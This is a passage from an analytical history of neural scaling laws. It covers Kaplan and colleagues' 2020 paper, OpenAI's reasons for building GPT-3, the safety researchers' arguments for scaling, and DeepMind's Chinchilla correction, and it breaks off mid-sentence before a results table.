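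Two colleagues soon measured how large such improvements can be. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier that had made neural networks popular in 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less compute than in 2012, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Over the same period, cheaper hardware alone would have given a gain of about 11 times. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the efficiency gain up to 2018, which was 25 times, by the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs. They estimated that the largest experiments had about 7.5 million times as much "effective" compute as in 2012, and called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work. Even so, it shows why a forecast based on the scaling laws alone could underestimate the pace of progress, since the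 laws give the return on compute for today's methods and the methods keep improving.

### The limits the authors stated

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws, and they called the relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious". They wrote that without a theory, it is hard to know when to trust the formulas. They hoped someone would find a "statistical mechanics" that would explain their curves as the physics of molecules explains the behaviour of gases.

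The researchers also listed limitations of their experiments. The joint formula fitted poorly for the smallest samples of text. They had not tried different ways of preventing overfitting, which might have changed the results when data was scarce. They had tuned the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, but thought they might have neglected some other setting that affects scaling. They were not confident in their predictions of the critical batch size at losses far outside the range they had tested.

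The scaling laws also imply a limit, because they contradict each other if extended far enough. In compute-optimal training, data grows only as about C^0.27, where C is compute, so the law for data lets the loss fall no faster than about C^−0.03. The law for compute predicts a faster fall, C^−0.05, and eventually a lower loss than the training data allows. The researchers estimate that this happens at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, with 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7. These numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because small changes in the exponents move the crossing point a long way.

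At least one of the laws therefore had to fail at or before that point, where models would be several hundred times larger than the largest one tested. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also offered a bolder guess, that the crossing might mark where a Transformer has learned everything reliable it could learn from text, so that 1.7 would be roughly the unpredictability of language itself.

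Nobody had yet seen the loss trend for language models flatten. Nine months after the January paper, an overlapping group of OpenAI researchers saw signs that loss would eventually level off for other kinds of data. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) studied models of images, video, images paired with text, and mathematical problems. In all four, the loss followed a power law plus a constant, which is the part of the loss that no increase in scale would remove. The results also supported the January paper's conjecture that similar laws would hold outside language.

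Last, Kaplan and colleagues warned in their discussion that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". They compared loss to the size of an economy, which grows steadily and does not show the particular inventions behind the growth. A model's loss might likewise fall smoothly while the model suddenly gained a new ability. They said it would be important to find out whether lower loss leads to better performance on language tasks, which researchers were still debating years later.

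This passage comes closer to a safety concern than anything else in the paper. If dangerous abilities can appear while the loss curve stays smooth, then forecasting loss is a poor way to anticipate them, and anyone who wanted the forecasts for safety purposes would have had reason to say so. The researchers wrote of "improvements" and "changes in capability" but gave no harmful examples.

### The text as evidence of motive

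"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" does not mention safety, policy, misuse or risk in its introduction, discussion or list of caveats. Kaplan and colleagues open with a scientific reason for studying language, which is that people can express most reasoning tasks in it and the world's text provides plenty of data. They call their laws a "predictive framework" for how well language models perform, and they do not discuss how such models might affect society.

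The 2020 paper's reference list also leaves out "AI and Compute", OpenAI's study of the growth in training compute, even though Amodei was an author of both. McCandlish and colleagues, including Amodei, had cited the study at the start of their 2018 technical paper on batch sizes. A reader who wanted to make a forecast from the scaling laws would have needed that study, because the laws give the loss for a given amount of compute and the study shows how fast that amount was growing.

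The paper's practical advice favors larger models and would have been useful to an engineer hoping to train one. "Big models may be more important than big data", the researchers wrote, and they recommended more work on model parallelism, which means splitting one network across many chips. A developer who follows the allocation rule soon has a model too large for a single chip. The researchers discussed giving different layers to different chips, dividing wide layers between chips, and using networks in which only some of the connections are active. They also suggested that it might be worth speeding up the early part of training.

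Nothing in the paper rules out a concern for safety, since someone might want larger models in order to study their dangers early. But anyone judging by the text alone would conclude that its authors were physicists looking for regularities and engineers looking for efficient ways to train models.

### The people the authors thanked

The acknowledgements name eleven people, with thanks "for discussions and for feedback on drafts". Four of them worked on AI risk, policy or forecasting:

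- Paul Christiano led the OpenAI safety team that trained AI systems from human feedback.
- Ajeya Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the funder of work on AI risk. Later in 2020 she circulated a long draft forecast of when AI might transform the world, based on how much compute it would take to train such a system.
- Jack Clark ran OpenAI's policy work and wanted governments to measure AI progress.
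- Danny Hernandez worked on the Foresight team and was a co-author of "AI and Compute".

Cotra's name is the most telling because she didn't work at OpenAI and her forecast depended on what a given amount of compute can achieve, the question the paper addressed. Her name shows that the authors were in touch with at least one person who would use such results to estimate when dangerous AI might arrive. Clark's and Hernandez's names show that the results reached OpenAI's own policy and forecasting staff before publication.

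The list does not show that any of the four suggested the project, or what they said about it. In 2018 the authors had credited Christiano with initial ideas, but in 2020 they thanked everyone in the same words, so he may have discussed the dangers of rapid progress with them or corrected an equation. Several of the other seven had no particular connection to AI risk. Jason Eisner, a computational linguist, and Brice Ménard, an astrophysicist, were Kaplan's colleagues at Johns Hopkins. Given who worked at OpenAI, the authors could have thanked the same people for a project with purely scientific aims.

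The paper has a stronger connection to safety through its authors. Amodei, who guided the project, was leading OpenAI's safety team when he discussed "AI and Compute" on the podcast Software Engineering Daily, according to the programme notes for the episode *OpenAI*.

### Whether the silence has an innocent explanation

The 2020 paper may leave out safety simply by convention. In December 2018, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei had put their concern about safety in the web summary they wrote for OpenAI and left it out of the technical paper. The same three people led or guided the 2020 project, so one would expect a second technical paper to omit safety even if their views had not changed. In May 2018, Amodei, Hernandez and their colleagues had also raised safety in a web article, OpenAI's *AI and compute*, where they argued that the mere possibility of rapid progress made it "critical to start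 addressing both safety and malicious use of AI today".

Not everyone followed this convention. In May 2020, Hernandez and Brown began a technical paper by arguing that policymakers, economists and others needed measurements of AI progress to decide "how much money and attention to invest in AI". They ended by hoping that their work would help people forecast. Brown had also co-written the scaling paper, and Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei commented on the new one. Hernandez and Brown also suggested that forecasters could use the scaling laws to estimate how much larger older models would have had to be to match newer ones.

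| Date | Work | Form | Stated concern with society |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | OpenAI, on the growth of compute | Web article | Safety, misuse and policy |
| December 2018 | McCandlish and colleagues, on batch sizes | Technical paper | None in the main text |
| December 2018 | OpenAI, on the same results | Web article | Safety and policy |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues, on scaling laws | Technical paper | None |
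| May 2020 | Hernandez and Brown, on efficiency | Technical paper | Policy and forecasting, but not safety |

Hernandez and Brown's May 2020 paper shows that Kaplan and colleagues could have added a paragraph about policymakers without breaking any rule of the field. It is weaker evidence that Kaplan and colleagues did not have policymakers in mind. Hernandez and Brown had to explain why a history of efficiency gains mattered, because it is of little direct use to someone training a model. Machine-learning researchers did not need to be told why a method for predicting loss was useful. Even Hernandez, who belonged to what he called a safety team, wrote about investment and forecasts in the May paper without mentioning danger.

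The convention of technical papers also can't explain why OpenAI's web page for the scaling laws carried only an abstract, and not an article like the ones from 2018. The researchers may have been busy, or they may not have wanted to advertise a recipe for larger models, either because they feared a race or because OpenAI hoped to win one. But they published the recipe in full, which fits poorly with secrecy for either reason. The authors had stated their concern about safety in such an article 13 months earlier, and in January 2020 they passed up the chance to do so again. This is weak evidence against safety as the main purpose of the project, because their earlier statement had described a continuing programme of such research and they had not withdrawn it.

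## 2019 and 2020: how OpenAI used the results and why its safety staff argued for scaling

### Secrecy at OpenAI

A month after the scaling paper appeared, *MIT Technology Review* published a long, critical profile of OpenAI, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, by Karen Hao (2020). Hao reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with human-like abilities in all areas, would arrive, and that half of them predicted it would probably come within 15 years.

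Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office and interviewed nearly three dozen people, many of whom insisted on anonymity. Her main charge was that competition and the need for money had eroded the company's founding ideals, and that it was "obsessed with maintaining secrecy". A reader quoted this charge to open a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*. One participant relayed the view of Rao Kambhampati, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, that the article read like a hit piece without an actual hit. Another replied that people will expect a company called OpenAI to be open about its work. The dispute was mostly about Hao's tone and how open OpenAI was obliged to be.

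A more specific charge is that OpenAI withheld the Foresight team's scaling results from the public for about six months because it saw them as a competitive advantage. On the same account, its leaders took the results as support for spending heavily on compute. This account is less well established than the broader claim that OpenAI was secretive, so any argument that relies on it holds only if the account is true.

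If OpenAI did hold the results back for commercial advantage, it acted against the aim of informing AI policy, which McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei had stated in December 2018. Governments can't prepare for a trend they don't know about, and six months is a long delay when the compute used in the largest training runs is growing tenfold a year.

OpenAI could also have had a safety reason to withhold the results. The curves showed that more compute would reliably produce a better model, and rivals who learned this might have started a race. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3 begun in 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the atomic bomb. Wiener thought the only secret worth keeping had been that a bomb was possible, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already halfway to finding it. OpenAI's staff were familiar with this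 kind of reasoning. The company's 2018 charter had warned that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, and in 2019 it delayed the full release of GPT-2 for about nine months, citing the risk of misuse.

But OpenAI announced that it was holding GPT-2 back and explained why, and it made no such announcement about the scaling results. It also published the whole recipe in January 2020. Someone worried about a race could have told governments about the trend early and kept the recipe private. A six-month delay would have been too short to prevent a race but long enough to plan the next model. Many research groups also take about that long to finish their experiments and write a paper. A company loses nothing commercially by keeping a useful result from competitors, so the delay would not be evidence of a safety motive.

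OpenAI's general strategy is easier to establish, and that strategy alone gave it a reason to want the scaling laws. Hao's article *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, quoted by a reader on the web forum Tildes, describes two theories about AGI. In one, researchers already have the techniques they need and only have to scale and assemble them, while in the other they need an entirely new approach. Hao placed OpenAI almost exclusively at the "scale-and-assemble" end, and wrote that most of its breakthroughs had come from applying far more compute to ideas from other laboratories.

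### The decision to build GPT-3

OpenAI made its largest use of the results in GPT-3, which it announced in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI's researchers cited the scaling study to explain why they had trained such large models on relatively little text.

Hao's later book, *Empire of AI* (2025), traces the decision to 2019. Microsoft was considering an investment, and Bill Gates was the one holdout. He wanted an assistant that could digest books and help with research, and he was not excited by a system that played video games or a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. In April 2019 a small group from OpenAI flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which eased his doubts enough for the deal to go ahead.

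As part of its investment, Microsoft was to supply a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, then the most powerful available for training neural networks. Amodei wanted to train a single language model on all of them. Researchers at the time considered a model large if they trained it on a few dozen chips, and many of Amodei's colleagues doubted that his plan would work. Some argued for growing the models in smaller steps, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable.

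According to Hao, Amodei insisted on using the full 10,000 chips, and other leaders backed him for their own reasons. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in very large Transformers. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. Given their support, OpenAI would probably have built a much larger model even without a safety argument. But Amodei, who pushed hardest for using all the chips, had also overseen much of OpenAI's safety research.

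The scaling laws helped the plan's supporters answer some of the doubters' objections. The formula for compute predicted a loss of about 2.66 for an efficiently trained model of about GPT-2's size and about 1.76 for a run on the scale of GPT-3. That is like narrowing the next token from 14 equally likely options to 6. The formula could not predict what a model with that loss would be able to do, so colleagues who wanted smaller steps still had a reason for them.

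### GPT-3 as a test of the law

Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for compute, which they published four months before the model's announcement, predicts

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / 3,640)^0.050 ≈ 1.76

The researchers who built GPT-3 fitted a new line to their own results. With *The Scaling Hypothesis*' rounding of their formula, the line gives

L = 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048 ≈ 1.73

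The two values are within 2% of each other, although GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than any model used to fit the earlier formula. The agreement is less exact than it looks. The 1.73 figure is a point on a fitted line, not a measurement of GPT-3. Loss also depends on the test text, and changing the text can move it by more than 2%. Kaplan and colleagues had trained and tested mainly on web pages that Reddit users recommended, while GPT-3 learned from a broader mixture. Finally, the 2020 formula counts the compute a run would need with very small batches. If GPT-3 had trained at the critical batch size, half its compute would count, and the prediction would rise to about 1.83.

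Even a gap of 5% would be a good result for such a long extrapolation, and the forecast could easily have failed. GPT-3's compute was already within the range where Kaplan and colleagues thought their laws might break down. *The Scaling Hypothesis* records that Branwen, who followed the field closely, had expected returns to diminish by the time models reached about 100 billion parameters, because some other companies' large models had seemed disappointing. GPT-3 was well past that size, and the curve still had no visible bend.

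OpenAI followed the direction of the 2020 advice more closely than its numbers. The rule of thumb that training costs six operations per parameter per token implies that GPT-3 processed about 300 billion tokens:

3,640 × 8.64 × 10^19 / (6 × 1.75 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^11

For the same compute, OpenAI's own allocation rule gives a model of about 500 billion parameters, or 300 billion if it is trained at the critical batch size. OpenAI built a smaller model than this rule gives and trained it on more text. By the standards of the time, the model was still very large for a fairly small amount of text.

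GPT-3 could often learn a new task, such as unscrambling words, from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. This was its most surprising ability, and the formula did not predict it. Branwen thought nothing in the usual test scores gave any reason to expect the full range of what GPT-3 could write, and he knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively where such abilities would appear. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a smooth loss curve could hide gains of this kind.

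### The same curves for images, video and mathematics

In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues extended the laws beyond language. Of the 2020 paper's authors, Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei, Brown, Radford and Gray also worked on this study, as did Benjamin Mann, who later joined Anthropic's founding group. The team used almost the same Transformer throughout, with small changes to settings such as its width and depth, and described each kind of data with the formula

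L(C) = L_∞ + (C_0 / C)^α

L_∞ is the irreducible loss, which the researchers interpreted as the unpredictability of the data itself. The second term is the reducible loss, and they read it as the distance between the model's predictions and the true pattern in the data. Their fitted exponents imply quite different returns to compute:

| Data | Irreducible loss (per token) | Fall in reducible loss from ten times the compute |
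|---|---|---|
| Text | none detected | 10% |
| Images of 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 35% |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 21% |
| Video | 0.95 | 28% |
| Mathematical problems | 0.14 | 32% |

Loss fell most slowly for text, the only kind of data in the table without an estimated floor. Even GPT-3's loss curve did not flatten enough to give a meaningful estimate of how unpredictable language is. The curve therefore gave a forecaster in October 2020 no evidence that language models were about to stop improving.

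The team also took models trained to generate small images and trained them further to classify photographs. Larger models classified better, even at sizes where their loss at generating images had nearly reached its floor. The team concluded that a flattening loss curve doesn't necessarily mean that larger models have nothing more to learn. A government that waited for the curve to level off before relaxing could therefore relax too early.

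Model size helped less when the researchers tested models on mathematical problems harder than those in their training. Larger models still did better, but models that did equally well on familiar problems did about equally well on the harder ones, whatever their size.

This project looks less like product development than GPT-3 does. Customers had no need for a model of images eight pixels wide, but such images are useful to researchers because a network can learn to model them almost perfectly, which lets researchers see the whole loss curve, including the level where it flattens out. That fits curiosity about how networks learn or a wish to forecast their performance, but it has little to do with deciding what to sell. Engineers did have an obvious use for one result, that the best model size grew with roughly the 0.7 power of compute for every kind of data. This suggested that the advice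 to put most new compute into larger models applied well beyond text.

### Why forecasting did not require GPT-3

Forecasting AI progress requires many small models and an occasional larger one to check that the trend still holds. GPT-3 provided that check, but a model one-tenth its size could have done so too, with about one twenty-third of the compute under the 2020 allocation rule. At 17.5 billion parameters, it would still have been more than ten times larger than anything Kaplan and colleagues had tested. For forecasting, the staff who wanted to grow the models in smaller steps were proposing the better programme.

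Amodei and others who cared about safety therefore had to give different reasons for building a model as large as GPT-3. They argued that a large model would be useful for safety research, would keep OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals, or would prevent a more sudden jump in AI capabilities later. These arguments are separate from the safety reasons for studying scaling laws, and someone could accept either without the other.

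### Models that could discuss human values

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. Christiano, Brown, Amodei and several colleagues described it in June 2017. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns from many of these choices to predict what people will prefer, and the system learns to behave in ways that the network predicts they will like. In their experiments, people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. One early task was to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

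Amodei wanted to apply the method to language, because people can't convey much about right and wrong by choosing between backflips, but GPT-1 was too weak. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". He worked with Radford, and his safety researchers helped train the models that led to GPT-2. Geoffrey Irving, a research lead on OpenAI's safety staff, also argued for larger language models in a memo, which he took with him to DeepMind in October 2019.

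This is good evidence that safety was one of Amodei's reasons for wanting larger models. Although Hao's book came out in 2025, Amodei was speaking before GPT-3 and Anthropic existed. His team also acted on the idea. In September 2019, Christiano, Irving, Brown, Amodei and others published a method for training GPT-2 on people's preferences.

Critics object that RLHF mainly made language models useful enough to sell. The 2017 paper partly supports them, because it presented the method as an efficient way to get systems to do complex tasks, and its abstract didn't mention catastrophe. The critics add that companies have mostly used RLHF to make models polite and prevent obviously harmful answers, which customers and regulators would have demanded anyway. In their view, it has done little to show how to control a system that acts on its own.

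Christiano replied in a 2023 essay that RLHF was an obvious next step which others would soon have taken, and that researchers needed it before they could try more ambitious ways of supervising AI. The second point is the better defence of his motives, since people can believe a step is inevitable and still choose not to take it. But it only justifies building models good enough for the research, not the largest a company can afford. The 2019 experiments had already shown that safety researchers could begin with GPT-2. They may have needed something more capable to go further, but nobody knew whether that meant 5 billion parameters or 175 billion, and research needs can't explain why Amodei wanted to skip the sizes in between.

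### A lead over less careful rivals

OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 could help people produce propaganda and spam, and a larger model would presumably be more dangerous. By Hao's account, Amodei argued that this was a reason to scale language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He expected other companies to build such models soon if OpenAI did not. In his view, if OpenAI built one well before they did, it could use the extra time to make the model safe, whereas a company in a close race would have to release quickly. By this reasoning, GPT-3 had to be as big as possible, because a modest improvement on GPT-2 would have given OpenAI little lead time.

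Amodei's argument holds only if several things are true. Rivals must be close behind, or OpenAI has no need to hurry. The lead must also last long enough to be useful, so OpenAI's progress must not prompt rivals to speed up, and the people who want to spend that time on safety must control when the company releases the model.

Hao disputes that rivals were close. She concludes that no other company, including Google, invested without reservation in scaling language models until ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, appeared at the end of 2022. Branwen made a similar observation at the time in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, writing that Google and DeepMind had the money, people and computers to match GPT-3 but did not believe in scaling as Sutskever and Amodei did. Amodei could fairly reply that he couldn't have known this in 2019, and that others were also building larger models, such as the 17-billion-parameter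 model Microsoft had trained by early 2020. But his reason for haste was weaker if his rivals were slow, and it is hard to see how he could have been confident that they would move quickly.

OpenAI also kept giving away its lead by publishing its work. Connor Leahy, then a student, used its published descriptions to train his own version of GPT-2 while the company was still withholding the original. OpenAI then published both the scaling laws and GPT-3's results. The lead-time argument does not explain well why OpenAI published the scaling paper, because publishing it fits the aim of informing the world about AI progress much better than the aim of staying ahead.

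The people who wanted to wait also lacked control over the release. OpenAI began offering commercial access to GPT-3 in June 2020, a month after announcing the model. Hao reports that some of Anthropic's future founders complained to individual board members about Altman. They thought he had made the Microsoft deal and GPT-3's deployment inevitable while letting dissenters believe they still had a say. If that is right, Amodei sincerely wanted a delay and misjudged his employer. His argument still helped produce a model that OpenAI sold almost at once, and a more cautious person might have settled who controlled the release before training it.

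The scaling laws might have warned the public about rapid progress, but when the group decided to leave OpenAI, it used them to judge how quickly it had to go. One of those who left told Hao that the laws meant the cost of training leading models would keep rising, so anyone who wanted to start a competitor was "on a clock".

### The hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is computing power that AI developers could use but have not yet used. Suppose, with invented figures, that the largest training run uses one-thousandth of the compute a rich company could buy. If developers double their largest run every year, they will reach that limit in about ten years, and each doubling will lower the loss by about 3%, according to the 2020 formula for compute. If they hold back for years and one company then uses all the compute it can buy in one run, the loss will fall by 29% at once. Everyone else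 will get no experience with the models in between, when mistakes would have done less harm.

In the same 2023 essay, Christiano wrote that this was a fairly common argument and motivation at OpenAI in its early days. People there thought that if progress were slower, whoever built powerful AI would be able to scale it up far more explosively. In hindsight, he judged that the effect was real and guessed that it was larger than the whole benefit of the extra safety work that slower progress five years earlier would have allowed. Christiano is a useful witness because he led safety work at OpenAI and did not help found Anthropic. But he was defending his own research and writing in retrospect, so his essay is better evidence that people made the argument than that it determined any decisions in 2019.

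Developers could certainly have trained much larger models in 2020. GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million in computing, and Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimated that models with trillions of parameters would need perhaps $10 million to $100 million, which several companies could easily have paid. GPT-3 used only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program DeepMind trained in 2017. Branwen concluded that few organisations believed the money would be well spent, and that this, rather than any technical limit, was the obstacle.

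The main objection is that demand for hardware increases its supply. When OpenAI trained larger models, Microsoft built more data centres and Nvidia made more chips, so the stock of computing power grew even as developers used more of it. The objection is weaker if other customers would have bought the chips anyway. In 2019 much of the demand came from video games and ordinary cloud computing, and chip makers would have supplied those customers whatever OpenAI did. That defence grew much less convincing as AI companies became the chip makers' most important customers.

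Someone who only wants to win can also make the overhang argument. Altman repeated it in 2023, when he wrote that many people at OpenAI favoured an early but gradual arrival of AGI, partly because it would leave less of an overhang. He later tried to raise money in the United Arab Emirates for new chip factories, which would have added to the available hardware instead of using up what already existed. His behaviour doesn't refute the argument, but it does mean that an OpenAI manager's use of it is weak evidence of that manager's motives.

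Critics also object that the argument assumes powerful AI is inevitable. If governments could ban or limit large training runs, unused chips would be much less dangerous. Hernandez thought in 2020 that such coordination was too far away to consider, and if he was right, the case for gradual scaling is stronger. The overhang argument also depends the most on forecasting, since nobody can tell how large the jump might be without knowing how much compute is available and what it could achieve. Foresight was measuring both. Those measurements could have supported limits on training runs just as well as building GPT-3. The argument also does not fit GPT-3 well, because a model 117 times the size of the last one was a sudden jump too.

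## 2020 to 2022: what the results told other companies about where returns lay

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published in January 2020, showed rival companies where spending was likely to bring returns. More compute would lower a language model's loss by a predictable amount, and the details of the network's design mattered much less. Both findings have largely held up. Kaplan and colleagues also advised putting most new compute into larger models instead of more text. That advice was wrong, and for about two years several companies built models that were too large for the amount of text they used.

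### How outsiders read the results

Few outsiders acted on the results at first. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had met with "remarkably little interest from researchers" in May 2020. He had studied the scaling curves and thought their regularity made building large models more like statistics than AI. He extrapolated GPT-3's curve to a thousand times as much compute and predicted a loss of about 1.24, down from 1.73. He didn't know what a model with that loss could do, or of anyone else who knew.

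Branwen also thought an arms race was unlikely, and tried to explain why richer laboratories weren't copying OpenAI. He thought Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea, and that DeepMind expected to invent the components of general intelligence one at a time, scaling up each one only after finding the right algorithm for it. On 26 October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3's announcement, he noted that nobody besides OpenAI had yet passed Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model, excluding designs that use only some of their parameters on each token.

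Branwen was probably wrong about DeepMind even then. DeepMind collected the text for Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model, in November 2020, according to *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). A laboratory can spend a year or more preparing and training such a model before outsiders hear of it, so the lack of announcements in 2020 is weak evidence that other laboratories were ignoring the scaling results. By May 2022, when he wrote *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalled how researchers had scoffed at GPT-3 and remarked on how much had changed.

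### The models of 2021 and early 2022

In August 2021 the Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1, a model with 178 billion parameters. A participant in *New GPT-3 competitor*, an online discussion that month, pointed out that two Asian models, HyperCLOVA and PanGu-α, had already matched or passed GPT-3's size. But the public had no meaningful access to those models, whereas AI21 offered free access to Jurassic-1. VentureBeat's *Stuck in GPT-3's waitlist* suggested Jurassic-1 to people still waiting for OpenAI to give them access to GPT-3.

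DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) later compared the largest models of the period and corrected OpenAI's advice on allocating compute. The last column below divides the paper's token counts by its parameter counts.

| Model | Developer | Date of paper | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
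| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | January 2022 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| LaMDA | Google | January 2022 | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |

The developers themselves gave OpenAI's scaling laws some of the credit. Rae and colleagues cited the 2020 paper for the power law between loss and model size, and wrote that GPT-3 had then achieved the predicted gains. The researchers who planned BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, also cited the 2020 laws and used scaling behaviour to choose its size.

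In *Jurassic-1*, AI21's Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) call GPT-3 the inspiration for their models and remark that "size does matter". They trained on the same number of tokens as GPT-3, partly imitated its mixture of text, and took their learning rates and batch sizes from OpenAI's published settings. They changed the network's shape, using 76 layers instead of 96, because of a separate theory that every model size has an ideal depth. Their model generated text up to 23% faster than GPT-3's design on the same hardware, but the two had the same average score, 66.7%, on a set of tests without worked examples. That fits OpenAI's finding that shape has little effect on how well a model predicts text, although Jurassic-1 also had a larger vocabulary.

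Microsoft and Nvidia gave a more general reason in the abstract of *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which attributes the rapid growth in model size to the success of earlier models. Their researchers concentrated on how to divide such a large network among many chips, a problem Kaplan and colleagues had recommended working on.

Later writers have sometimes credited the 2020 paper with too much influence. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) say in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that the 2020 paper influenced the sizes of GPT-3 and several later models, and they cite seven papers. One of these describes Megatron-LM, an Nvidia model from September 2019, four months before OpenAI published its results.

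Companies seem to have copied GPT-3 more than they used OpenAI's formula, since all five models in the table are smaller than the formula would have made them. For Gopher's compute, the formula gives about 800 billion parameters, or about 490 billion if the developer trains at the critical batch size, and between 120 and 200 billion tokens. But DeepMind used 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 had, and built a model 1.6 times its size. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that many developers had settled on about 300 billion tokens by following both Kaplan and colleagues and GPT-3's training setup.

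### Chinchilla

Like OpenAI, Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million.

They estimated the answer in three ways. They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and picked out the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets, tried many model sizes at each, and looked for the lowest point on the resulting curve. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

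L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The next term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the last is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget can enlarge the model only by cutting the text. The best split is the point where a 1% larger model would gain exactly as much as the lost text would cost:

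α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

It follows that the best model size grows as C^(β / (α + β)) and the best amount of text as C^(α / (α + β)). If α and β are about equal, both grow as the square root of compute. All three methods gave roughly that result:

| Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Best run at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best size at nine fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
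| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With ten times the compute, a developer following DeepMind's result would make both the model and the amount of training text about 3.2 times larger. Under OpenAI's rule, the developer would have made the model more than five times larger and used almost twice as much text.

The researchers then tested their result by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. They had predicted that the best size for that budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so they chose 70 billion and trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text.

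The formula shows why this should help. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, led to revised constants for it. With those constants, the formula gives:

| Model | Floor (E) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 1.999 |
| Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

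Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from having too little text. Shrinking the model raised the loss by 0.031, and the extra text lowered it by 0.057. The revised constants also raise the formula's exponent for model size from 0.46 to 0.51, closer to the other two methods' estimates.

Chinchilla did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, despite a difference of only 0.025 in loss. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. In 2021, a group of competitive forecasters had expected the best score to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023, so Chinchilla passed the second figure more than a year early. It also beat Gopher on 58 of 62 varied tasks in another collection, BIG-bench.

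Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two models to compare at full scale. They had also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the mixture of text and the way they split text into tokens. Chinchilla's training text was four times as long and so more likely to include some of the test material, which led them to give less weight to tests of text prediction. None of these points is likely to explain the whole gap, since they had predicted an advantage from smaller runs before training Chinchilla. At high computing budgets, they also saw signs that the best model size was growing more slowly than their rule implied, so even Chinchilla might have been too large for its budget.

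DeepMind's runs corrected part of OpenAI's 2020 results, but they also showed loss falling predictably with compute. Unlike OpenAI's main laws, DeepMind's formula includes a floor below which loss cannot fall. Branwen's extrapolated loss of 1.24 is well below that floor. Losses on different texts aren't strictly comparable, but the gap shows how far off a prediction can be when someone extends a pure power law by a factor of a thousand.

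### Why OpenAI's allocation rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's schedule for the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, had skewed its results. Developers usually raise the rate gradually at the start and lower it towards the end, which improves the final loss. OpenAI had planned every run for about 130 billion tokens, and for shorter runs it used the loss at earlier points, before the rate had fallen. That made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedule.

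Porian and colleagues tested this explanation and found that it was mostly wrong. They analysed over 900 training runs, first reproducing OpenAI's method and then changing it one step at a time. On one of their two collections of web text, the results were:

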